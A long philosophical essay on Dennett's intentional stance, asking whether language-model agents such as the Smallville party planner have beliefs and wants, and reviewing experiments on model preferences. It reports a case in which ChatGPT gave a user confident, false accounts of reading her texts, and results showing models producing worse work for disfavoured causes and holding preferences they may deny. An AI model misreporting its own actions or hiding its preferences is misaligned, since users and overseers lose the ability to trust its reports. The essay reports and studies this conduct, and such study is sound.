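In a companion essay, *What Is Present to the Mind?*, Davidson compares the sentences we use to report beliefs to the numbers we use to report measurements. The air can be at both 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. In the same way, two different sets of sentences can both capture what someone thinks. Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of a thought could both be correct. Davidson thinks this objection is like supposing that a yardstick must change when we call it 36 inches long instead of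 a yard.

Dennett calls Davidson's temperature analogy flawed, because people who use different scales never make different bets. A thermostat set to 68°F heats a house exactly as one set to 20°C does. Brown and Jones do make different bets, including one on whether Ella would live. The analogy better suits the two readings of the thermostat and the candle, because both readings always lead to the same predictions.

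Davidson could reply that he was talking about interpretations that capture *all* the significant features of a person's thoughts. Brown and Jones each get 20 predictions out of 100 wrong, so perhaps neither interpretation is good enough to count. But Dennett thinks we can be sure in advance that no interpretation of a person in terms of beliefs and desires will work perfectly, because nobody is perfectly rational or attentive. If he is right, rival interpretations of real people will always be more like Brown's and Jones's than like two thermometers.

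### Mutual agreement and astrology

*Real Patterns* also considers a more sceptical view, which Dennett attributes to the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Predicting one another from beliefs and desires may seem to work partly because everyone who does it encourages everyone else. Dennett labelled the position "irrealism" and conceded in 1993 that this did Rorty an injustice, but the view itself still needs an answer.

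Dennett answers by comparing our practice of ascribing beliefs and goals with astrology. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns and loyal followers, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. He also asks why a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. The obvious explanation is that the chart is accurate.

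Thermostats help Dennett here. People sometimes live up to what others expect of them, so some of our success in predicting them may come from a shared practice. Our expectations don't affect a thermostat. If a child says her candle will fool it, the furnace goes off or stays on whatever her family agrees to say about it. We don't need to describe a thermostat in terms of wants, but its behavior shows that such descriptions can succeed without anyone's cooperation.

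In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett says that calling his own position "mild realism" was at least a tactical mistake. He also once let Ned Block call him an instrumentalist, but writes "Never again" because people associate the label with the view that electrons, whales and mountains are no more real than the equator.

### Can a pattern make anything happen?

The worry that a pattern in behaviour can't cause that behaviour applies to wants as much as to beliefs. Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* took Dennett to be saying that beliefs cause nothing. He answered with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign, whose meaning makes a testable difference to the size of the crowd it draws. He thinks philosophers who disagree have relied too much on a few examples from physics and chemistry, where effects follow from general laws.

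The broker's want makes a testable difference too. If we change his mind about General Motors, he doesn't place the order, but if we change which hand he dials with, he still does. The thermostat's setting also passes this test, but its want and the position of its dial seem to be the same thing, so saying that the want warmed the room adds nothing to saying that the dial did.

By contrast, a fever or a cold wind can make a person want warmth, and that want can affect what she wears, where she sits and what she asks for. By naming the want, we connect its many possible causes with its many possible effects, which we can't do by naming any single cause or effect. This is Bennett's unity condition applied to causes.

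Ella's case shows a possible drawback of this account of causes. Brown says that her wish to die caused her to act, while Jones's interpretation includes no such wish and treats the act as noise. If no deeper fact settles whether she had the wish, then apparently no fact settles whether a wish caused her death. Her death still had causes, which a physiologist could in principle trace. But most of us would expect the question of whether she wanted to die to have an answer, and on Dennett's view it may not.

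### Is there a fact about what is an agent?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, interprets Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. The post recommends that we stop asking whether the systems we build will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, given the information we have. It also argues that even the beliefs and desires we experience from the inside result from parts of our minds taking the intentional stance towards other parts, or towards the mind as a whole.

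The post allows one objective fact: how well the intentional stance models a system *for a given observer*. Dennett's claim is stronger. The post treats the Martians as evidence that whether a system has beliefs and wants depends partly on the observer's abilities, whereas Dennett uses them to argue that even a brilliant observer can miss what is there. In *True Believers* he admits that his earlier presentation sometimes invited the observer-relative reading, which he says he wants to discourage.

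*Real Patterns* gives the post's interpretation more support, because Dennett leaves a choice to the observer there. But the choice is between two accounts of *which* beliefs and wants Ella has. Brown and Jones both treat her as having some, and the success of their predictions doesn't depend on who makes them.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* takes a position between the two. It presents the stance as optional and allows that a system's outward behaviour can generally be interpreted as that of an agent in many ways. Dennett could accept this, but he would add that some of these interpretations predict far better than others, and that the interpreter doesn't get to choose which ones do.

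The difference matters when an engineer calls a thermostat a device and a child calls it an agent. On the post's interpretation, each can be right from her own position. On Dennett's view, the thermostat is an intentional system for both of them, though barely, and the engineer doesn't need to treat it as one.

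## Do language-model agents have beliefs and wants on this view?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model (a neural network that produces text in response to text) chooses actions, uses tools and keeps a record of what it has done. Nobody can predict everything such an agent does with a rule of about ten words, as we can for a thermostat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that these agents have beliefs and desires according to "all viable" interpretationist theories and most other leading theories. They use this argument to reach a conclusion about whether AI systems can be well or badly off, but we can assess the argument separately.

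### A party in Smallville

Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short written description of its job, its relationships and its goals. From then on it works like this:

1. The agent receives descriptions in words of what is going on around it, and the program adds them to a file, the agent's "memory stream".
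2. Because the file soon gets long, the language model (a version of GPT-3.5) scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones.
3. The model draws more general conclusions from them, for example about what the agent values.
4. Each day the model writes a plan based on the previous day's memories and the agent's goals, and it can revise the plan as things happen.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a language model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. The file and the surrounding program make both possible.

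One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of Smallville, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little would unify these conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape. Describing each conversation as the language model's output for a certain text would be accurate, but it wouldn't help us predict the topic of the next one.

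### Interpretable, or interpretable and something more

For an interpretationist, the party planner has beliefs and desires if it is *suitably* interpretable as having them, and it seems to be. But a lot depends on what "suitably" means, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain with a distinction from the philosopher William Child. **Pure interpretationism** is the view that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. **Supplemented interpretationism** is the view that it is enough only if some further conditions hold.

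Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use thermometers to show why the pure view needs a further condition. We could say that a thermometer believes it is 18 degrees and wants to tell us so, and it will always show the reading that something with this belief and desire would show. Some versions of the pure view would then have to grant it both. According to them, Dennett avoids this by requiring that ascribing beliefs and desires explain the system *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. The thermometer fails this condition because the expansion of the liquid as it warms already explains everything the thermometer does.

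If Dennett held strictly to this condition, he would have to exclude the thermostat too, since we can predict its behavior just as well from the design stance. But he counts thermostats as intentional systems, so either he is closer to the pure view than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest, or he applies the condition loosely to simple devices.

The choice of version makes no difference for the party planner. Replacing "it wants to hold a party" with "it is built to plan a party" still relies on the intentional stance. Suppose the agent has invited half the town by Tuesday evening, and we want to predict what it will do on Wednesday. We can use "built to plan a party" to make that prediction only by working out what a person who wanted the party to succeed would do next, just as we did with the chess machine that is "built to win".

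So the agent counts as having beliefs and desires on both the pure view and the view with Dennett's supplement. The claim that it does so on "all viable" theories is stronger, since a theory could add any requirement, including a body, a childhood or consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss consciousness as part of a different family of theories. Eric Schwitzgebel, for instance, thinks that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On his view, an agent that behaves and reasons correctly but isn't conscious is a borderline case of a believer. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent that isn't conscious would have no desires.

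They reply that most theories don't tie belief or desire to consciousness, and that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. That is a fair reply to people who find the alien example convincing. But anyone who agrees with Galen Strawson that desire requires consciousness will probably say we should be no more confident that the aliens have desires than that they feel something.

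### Keeping the test and dropping the conclusion

Many philosophers accept that language models are interpretable in this way but deny that anything follows about what the models believe. David Chalmers offers terms for this position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In passages quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour is interpretable as showing that belief, and he defines *quasi-desire* the same way. This is exactly how interpretationists define belief, but Chalmers stipulates it as the meaning of a new word and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

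He says quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. By the same reasoning, a thermostat quasi-believes that the room is too cold.

Dennett made nearly the same proposal in 1971 with his "belief-analogues", but had dropped it by 1981. Someone who uses Chalmers's vocabulary can therefore agree with everything Dennett says about predicting language models without accepting his conclusion that systems predictable in this way have beliefs.

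Congdon thinks the vocabulary of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires applies too easily to be much use. ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and he thinks a modern language model differs from ELIZA in more than degree. Dennett's reply to Mark Richard, about how many new predictions we can make, partly answers this objection. Once we have said that ELIZA wants to know more about you, we can ascribe almost nothing else to it, whereas we could ascribe many more beliefs and wants to the agent that planned the party. But that is still a difference of degree, and Congdon wants to know whether the language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

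### The conditions a thermostat fails

The critics who accepted the general approach added conditions that exclude thermostats, and each of these conditions could be added to the view. The table shows how well a language-model agent meets the main ones. It also covers language, which Davidson required, and the varied senses and actions that Dennett gave his improved thermostat.

| Condition | Thermostat | Language-model agent |
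| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals that unite varied behaviour | Fails | Meets it |
| Inner representations | Has an inner state, but one without parts that can recombine | Disputed: it stores sentences, but critics doubt that we can identify beliefs inside the model |
| Varied senses and actions | Fails | Depends on the agent: partly met with text alone, more fully with cameras and tools |
| Language | Fails | Disputed: it writes fluently, but may not mean anything by it |
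| A history of learning | Fails | The model has one; whether the agent does is disputed |

**Unity.** Bennett's condition is about whether we can say what the situations and the responses have in common without mentioning the goal. An objector could say that everything the party planner does has a single cause, a network that produces likely text. But "it produces likely text" describes a recipe or a sonnet equally well, so it doesn't pick out what the invitations have in common with the questions about activities.

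Fodor thought that an agent with beliefs and desires must have inner representations that can be true or false, cause things to happen, and mostly obey our everyday generalisations about such states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in a Smallville agent's memory stream plainly qualify. A sentence there can be false, and changing it changes what the agent does. They conclude that these agents have a language of thought in Fodor's sense, and that the language is English.

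The sentences in an agent's text can be true or false and can affect what it does, but that doesn't seem enough to make them its beliefs. A person's diary also contains sentences that can be true or false, and reading them may change what she does, but the diary doesn't hold her beliefs. What an agent does about the sentence "Maria hasn't replied yet" depends on how the language model interprets it, so someone looking for beliefs may reasonably want to look inside the model.

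In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine the inner states of language models. They consider several theories of what makes an inner state represent something: that it carries information about the thing, that the thing causes it, that its structure mirrors the thing's, or that it has the function of standing for the thing. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each theory.

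Identifying a particular belief is harder. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers recommends interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. An obvious method is to list what beliefs, desires and intentions each typically do, then find a state in the network that does just one of these jobs and name it accordingly. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that "ecological worries" undermine the current tools for this in paradigm cases. It calls for evidence from behaviour as well, which is where Dennett thought we should start.

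In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives the example of a pot of water. If you ask a person in the kitchen whether the pot is full, she can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks we gradually need less caution about the word "belief" as we move to systems that take in images, and then to ones that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

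This closely resembles Dennett's series of improved thermostats. The Smallville agents fall somewhere in the middle, since they observe and act only through descriptions but can discover their mistakes about the town. An agent that expects a guest at the party and then reads that she isn't there can correct itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that the technology to connect such agents to cameras and robots already exists.

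An agent that writes invitations seems to have the language that Davidson required for belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a language model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. Because they assume that models lack these intentions, their argument can't be an independent reason to think that agents lack them.

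*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues in the opposite direction. In one example, a language model produces "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre. A library only passes on names already in its books, so the new name is hard to explain if language models are like libraries. The easiest explanation is that the model *intends* the name to stand for Robespierre, which also lets us predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has intentions.

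A third option, which Mallory (2023) takes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, is to treat conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the outputs mean something only within the fiction.

Under Davidson's own method, we can't settle the question of language before the question of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his remark that an interpreter who starts from scratch must arrive at a theory of belief and a theory of meaning at the same time. On his view, we could make sense of the invitations and the party only together.

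Dretske required that a system's inner states control its behaviour because of what they had indicated in the past. Training seems to produce such states in a language model. It adjusts billions of connections so that the model predicts text better, and a state that tracks something real may survive because it improves those predictions. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a similar argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that accurate beliefs might help a model predict the next word, just as they help people with tasks such as getting from Prague to Toronto.

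But Dretske thought that learning had to belong to the individual. The party planner never went through the training. It began with a written description and a model that was already trained. Some agents do learn afterwards, by adding to their files. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves the instructions for each new item it makes and uses them later to make more complicated ones. Whether this meets Dretske's requirement depends on whether the individual is the model, the file or the two together.

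A further condition applies only to wants. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, the philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that many language agents are genuine agents but thinks a state must do much more than represent a goal to count as a desire. For Nora, wanting tea included thinking about it and finding its absence unpleasant. Smallville agents have a little of this, because they consult their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserves attention, but they have nothing that obviously corresponds to the unpleasantness.

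### Which thing has the wants?

We had a small problem of this kind with the thermostat, because its beliefs depended on whether we counted the furnace as part of it. With language models, there are many more places to draw the line. In the passages Congdon summarises, Chalmers considers four candidates for what we are talking to:

- The *model* is the trained network, such as GPT-4o. Chalmers sets it aside because it is only a collection of numbers, which do nothing until some hardware uses them.
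- A *hardware instance* is a particular set of chips running the model. But the same chips serve many users, and a company can move a conversation to other chips without anyone noticing.
- A *virtual instance* is a running copy of the model that different chips may carry out at different times. This doesn't fit either, because a service can switch to another model in mid-conversation, and we still seem to be talking to the same thing.
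- A *thread* is a series of instances, each of which receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

Chalmers chooses the thread. Interpretationists have their own reason to make a similar choice, which Smallville illustrates. All its residents run on the same language model, but one of them has the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Crediting the model with wanting the party would lead to bad predictions about the other residents, so we predict better by crediting the agent whose file contains the goal. Simon, a commenter on the Substack blog pauldfr, recommends the same approach for chatbots. He thinks it is misguided to look for a single set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the overall model, and that we should assign them to agents "roughly individuated by the conversation".

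Congdon objects that even a thread may not last through a conversation. Two different models could in principle take turns supplying the next word, and he would expect the replies still to be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they last for a single word or part of a word. That may be a problem for someone who wants to know which physical process we are talking to, but it is less of a problem for Dennett, who ascribes the same beliefs to Ruth and Sally although they work differently inside. If the alternating models kept planning the same party, we could still predict their behavior in the same way.

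The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that a thread is a persisting interlocutor. A forum post, *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, defends it by comparing the thread to a shopping cart on a website. No single machine holds the cart, but it is there when we return, and we can rely on its contents. The comparison works well enough for wants. We don't need to decide whether an agent survives from one day to the next as a person does, so long as we can still use its goal on Monday to predict the invitations it sends on Tuesday.

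### The actor and the part

Another possible holder of the beliefs and wants is the character the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. Dung and Thormann (2026) find "a zoo of positions" that now share the idea that language models only play at being agents. If a model describes its stage fright, for example, we can understand the description as part of playing a certain kind of person.

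A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog shows how a model can represent a character's wants without having them. A language model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The model has him write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants, but we wouldn't conclude that the model wants the job. Perhaps the party planner's want, like David's, belongs to a character the model is representing and not to the model itself.

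David's ambition only leads to more sentences about David. The party planner's goal, however, leads to invitations that change what other residents do, and an agent with access to email or a bank account can affect people outside any story. Congdon mentions that Claude, Anthropic's model, sent appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. An interpretationist trying to predict what a system does will care more about those emails than about whether some author is behind the character.

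Congdon's strongest argument is that a model's quasi-beliefs are unstable. If he tells a model to act as a villain, they "invert instantly". He thinks that anything a single instruction can reverse is a prediction that fits its context and hardly deserves to be called a psychological state. Chalmers expects this kind of objection and replies that a core of consistency is enough for us to interpret a model as having quasi-beliefs, even if it is too inconsistent to have them in some areas.

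The thermostat also suggests that a want can be easy to change and still be a want by Dennett's standard. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 12 changes what the thermostat wants at once, and we can predict what it does from its want both before and after. But people don't usually change their aims because someone asks them to. If a model plays a helper or a villain on request, we can predict both performances by saying that it wants to play whatever part it has been given. This is probably a better interpretation than ascribing first one character's aims and then the other's. On this reading, to say that the model is role-playing is still to ascribe a want to it, though a rather thin one.

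We can tell an actor from his part by what he does when something happens that isn't in the play. A man playing Macbeth will stop trying to kill Duncan if the theatre catches fire. Dung and Thormann ask what evidence would support role-play explanations, so that people could apply the distinction between role play and genuine agency. The test is hard to run on a language model, because news of the fire would arrive as more text, which the model might treat as part of the play.

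Some preferences seem to persist when a model changes roles. Congdon's example is the support for animal welfare he finds across versions of Claude, though he thinks such preferences are rather sparse. If he is right, it would be sensible to ascribe the support for animal welfare to the model and the wish for a party to the agent. Interpretationism allows different wants to have different owners, just as we can say both that a company wants to expand and that its chief accountant wants to retire.

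### Good evidence, or a mistake?

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, agrees that ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, but he treats that usefulness as evidence of agency. For Dennett, any system that we can predict well enough from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He holds that the stance's success indicates agency without being what agency consists in, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive without being what her ability consists in.

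List's version is easier to accept than Dennett's because it treats a good explanation as evidence, and evidence can mislead. Someone could hold that ascribing wants to a language-model agent explains its behavior extremely well, and that this is good evidence it has wants, while accepting that it might have none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also rely on less than Dennett's definition. They focus on the weaker claim that something has beliefs if and only if it is suitably interpretable as having them, which leaves open what it is to have beliefs.

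List thinks we should ascribe choice to a system only where doing so is clearly superior to other explanations. He doesn't ascribe it to a thermostat, because describing the thermostat as a mechanism works as well and is by some standards simpler. He says the same of a chess computer, but this is less convincing. His simpler description is a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board, and nobody can predict a move from that rule without working out which move is best. If an AI system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, it qualifies as making choices for the same reason people do.

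Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks the intentional stance has caused a major problem. He describes it as an instinct that makes us credit anything that can hold even a partly sensible conversation with thoughts, feelings and sometimes consciousness. He says this instinct is wrong about language models, since nothing happens inside them except digital electronics. The models make the problem worse by writing phrases such as "I feel" and "I believe", which are common in their training data.

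This instinct covers much more than Dennett's method, which needs only beliefs, desires and enough rationality to connect them. Believing that a chatbot is lonely after its user logs off, for example, doesn't help the user predict its answers. The argument from electronics also proves too much, since it would apply equally to people. List quotes Dennett's remark that each of our cells is "a mindless mechanism", but a complete account of those cells wouldn't make it false that people want things. Worden would need to show why a description at one level rules out another in computers but not in brains.

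Worden's better argument comes from engineering. If a device multiplies numbers by looking them up in a huge table of unknown origin, and it passes 120 tests, we know only that it got those 120 right. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a short theory of how it works, and tests confirm the theory. Worden thinks we should believe a theory only if it contains less information than the data it accounts for. He says the only theory of a neural network is a list of billions of connection strengths, which no amount of testing could confirm.

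List and Worden start from the same complexity, but List takes it as a reason to explain the system as an agent, while Worden takes it as a reason to distrust every prediction about cases we haven't tested. Complexity alone supports neither conclusion. The weather is too complex to calculate exactly, and ascribing wants to it doesn't help. Against Worden, "it wants the party to succeed and believes that half the town hasn't heard about it" is also a theory, and a very short one. If it correctly predicted a few hundred of the agent's actions, the data would far outweigh it on Worden's own scale. Whether it would keep doing so in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question, which Worden answers in advance by counting only the list of connections as a theory.

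A conversation in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives Worden some support. A user named Guinzburg wanted ChatGPT's help with her own writing and asked early on how she should think of its capabilities. ChatGPT answered with confident assurances, but it later became clear that it wasn't retrieving her texts at all. Contrary to the view that such outputs are meaningless, the paper holds that the answer misled her because it had a plain meaning, which set a standard the chatbot couldn't meet.

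Under McCarthy's criterion for communication, ChatGPT either believed it had read the texts or was lying to her, and neither description seems to predict well what it would do next. A more careful interpreter would stop treating ChatGPT's statements about itself as reports of its beliefs, and would expect encouraging comments whether or not it had opened the texts.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan noted that when we say a phone thinks we are in the car park, everyone understands this as a useful turn of phrase. He urged more care with language models, because they are built very differently from us but often behave much as we do. A thermostat's messages can also be wrong, but it can't give its owner a false account of what it has done, as a language-model agent can.

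## How well do ascribed goals predict what language models do?

We need to find out how well ascribed goals predict what language models do, regardless of whether success in prediction is what makes something a believer, as Dennett thinks, or only evidence of agency, as List thinks. Researchers have mostly done this by asking models to choose between outcomes, inferring preferences from the answers, and checking whether those preferences predict anything else.

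### What a fair test needs

Suppose we ask a model whether it would rather receive a kayak or save a child from a terminal illness, and it chooses the child. We could say that it wants children to live. But most of the people whose writing it learned from would have given the same answer, so it could be imitating them, or it could be giving the sort of answer its developers trained it to give. All three explanations predict the same choice, so the choice doesn't favour any of them.

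A fair test has to use cases where the explanations make different predictions. We also need to specify the goals we ascribe to the model before we see the results. Otherwise we could adjust them to fit any result, as we could with the wants of Dennett's lectern. The test should also involve a new kind of situation. If we learn a man's tastes by asking him a hundred questions about restaurants, predicting where he eats on Friday is a greater success than predicting his answer to the next question.

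Saying that a model follows its prompt is hard to separate from ascribing a goal to it, because we can easily describe such a model as wanting to do what it is told. We can therefore ask both whether a model has preferences that didn't come from the prompt and how well it pursues a goal that did.

### Do a model's choices fit one scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the first question with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison ten times and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

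They then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale for each model. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both variances are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If the averages differ by 3, it should choose x about 98 per cent of the time.

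The larger the model, the more accurately the scale fitted to its choices predicted comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in about a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent.

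Most of these tests used more questions of the same kind, but in one the models answered freely, for example about which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. In that test, the largest models gave the answer that ranked highest on their own scale more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked options in much the same way when the questions were asked in seven languages, contained typing errors, labelled the options differently, or appeared in the middle of long software records. The order of the options did sometimes matter. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever of them was option A. But it always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o answers "A" every time when it is indifferent but has to choose.

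They argue that models have value systems that go beyond parroting, but two of their own findings leave room for imitation. First, larger models' rankings resemble one another more closely, which they think is probably because the models learned from much the same text. Second, a model told that it was a particular politician produced a ranking to match. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Since a model can produce an orderly set of preferences for someone it is playing, the order alone doesn't show that the preferences it gives without such a prompt are its own.

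The method turned up preferences that few people would have guessed. GPT-4o's scale implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny favouring any country when asked directly. Someone predicting how GPT-4o would act when Japanese and American lives were at stake could start from either the scale or the denial.

### Several rankings in one model

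Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that one scale is enough to predict a model's preferences. They gave seven openly available models all 1,225 possible pairs from each set of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

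Their test relies on a rule that holds if a model's preferences come from a single scale, with the same noise for every item. If the model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C at least as reliably as the stronger of those two preferences, because A and C are further apart on the scale. Suppose it picks A over B 99 per cent of the time, B over C 62 per cent, and A over C 74 per cent. These preferences don't form a cycle, but they break the rule because the last figure should be at least 99. Chawla and colleagues found more violations than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The preferences still failed the test when the wording and order of the options were fixed.

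The scales in *Utility Engineering* could still fit my example, because they give each outcome its own variance. If C's value were much less certain than the others, such a scale would produce exactly those figures. But no scale of either kind can produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues report one in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

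They suggest that such a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one or another each time it answers. Several rankings together often predicted held-back choices better than a single ranking did. For the choices about the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents.

Several rankings may be needed to account for these models' answers even if the models don't hold several sets of values. It took 4.9 rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of cities, although only one ranking is correct. The extra rankings there presumably reflect confusion, and so may some of the rankings needed for its answers about jokes or accidents. As with Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella, an extra pattern can improve the predictions without showing what the subject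 wants.

How researchers ask the question also affects how well a model's stated values match its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose what to do in 3,000 written dilemmas in which those values conflicted. They compared the rankings of values from the two tasks using a correlation that is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

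When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because this removed the comparisons on which it had no firm view. But when models could also answer the dilemmas this way, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few definite choices remained. Between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers to the abstract questions were neutral, depending on the model.

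Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and it made the match worse for Anthropic's Claude models. The result counts against explaining the choices by the values the models professed, and also against explaining them as simply following the prompt.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models' economic preferences changed with how the options were presented. It warns that if a model trading on someone's behalf makes choices that form a cycle, another trader could charge it a little for each swap, lead it back to where it started, and repeat.

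### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

If Nora wants tea, she will get up and make it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences that models show in forced choices similarly affect the models' work. Of the 2026 experiments, this is the closest to a fair test, because it measured the preferences first, then looked for their effects in a different kind of situation.

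The researchers first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes in four areas, which were saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. On average, the rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to work them out. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won a competition. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

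Three other language models compared each pair of entries without knowing which outcome went with which. If the models worked harder for what they preferred, the judges should have chosen those entries clearly more than half the time. Zhou and Ackerman made three further comparisons with the same kinds of task:

| What differed between the prompts | How often the judges chose the first version |
| --- | --- |
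| A highly ranked outcome, instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance overall, and it was no better than chance in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea to do well had a clear effect in 25 of them. The uncertainty in the first result allows for a small effect, up to about 54 per cent, but not one close to the effect of the plea.

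Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. Larger differences in ranking didn't lead to larger differences in quality. Models did no better with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't help. The models weren't already doing their best, because the plea improved their work.

Someone who still thinks that the models want these outcomes has two replies. First, wanting an outcome leads to effort only if one also believes that the effort will help, and a model may not believe that any sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure whether the models believed this, but the models wrote worse when the money would go to something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor altogether. Second, a conscientious translator does equally good work whichever charity gets her fee, even if she cares a great deal which one it is. That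 is true, but then her preference doesn't help us predict her translations, and we ascribed it to her in order to make predictions.

Prompt-following correctly predicts that a direct plea or a flattering role will change the work, and that the name of a country in the sponsor's promise won't. It doesn't obviously predict the effect of a harmful cause. In that case, it seems natural to say that the model doesn't want to help. But that aversion probably comes from its training, which is why Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes.

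Other work suggests that preferences predict some behaviour better than this. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive it. If that holds up, a preference may affect whether a model keeps going even when it doesn't affect how well it writes.

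### Pursuing a goal that someone else has set

People mostly give agents goals to pursue, such as fixing a program or booking a flight. If an agent fails, it may not have been trying, or it may have been unable to do the task. The formal measures of goal-directedness did not reliably distinguish these two cases.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Suppose a model can measure a block accurately when asked, and can work out which blocks make the tallest tower. If it then builds a shorter tower because it measured carelessly, the shortfall isn't due to a lack of ability. On four such tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. A working thermostat would be fully goal-directed by this standard, because it has one ability and always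 uses it.

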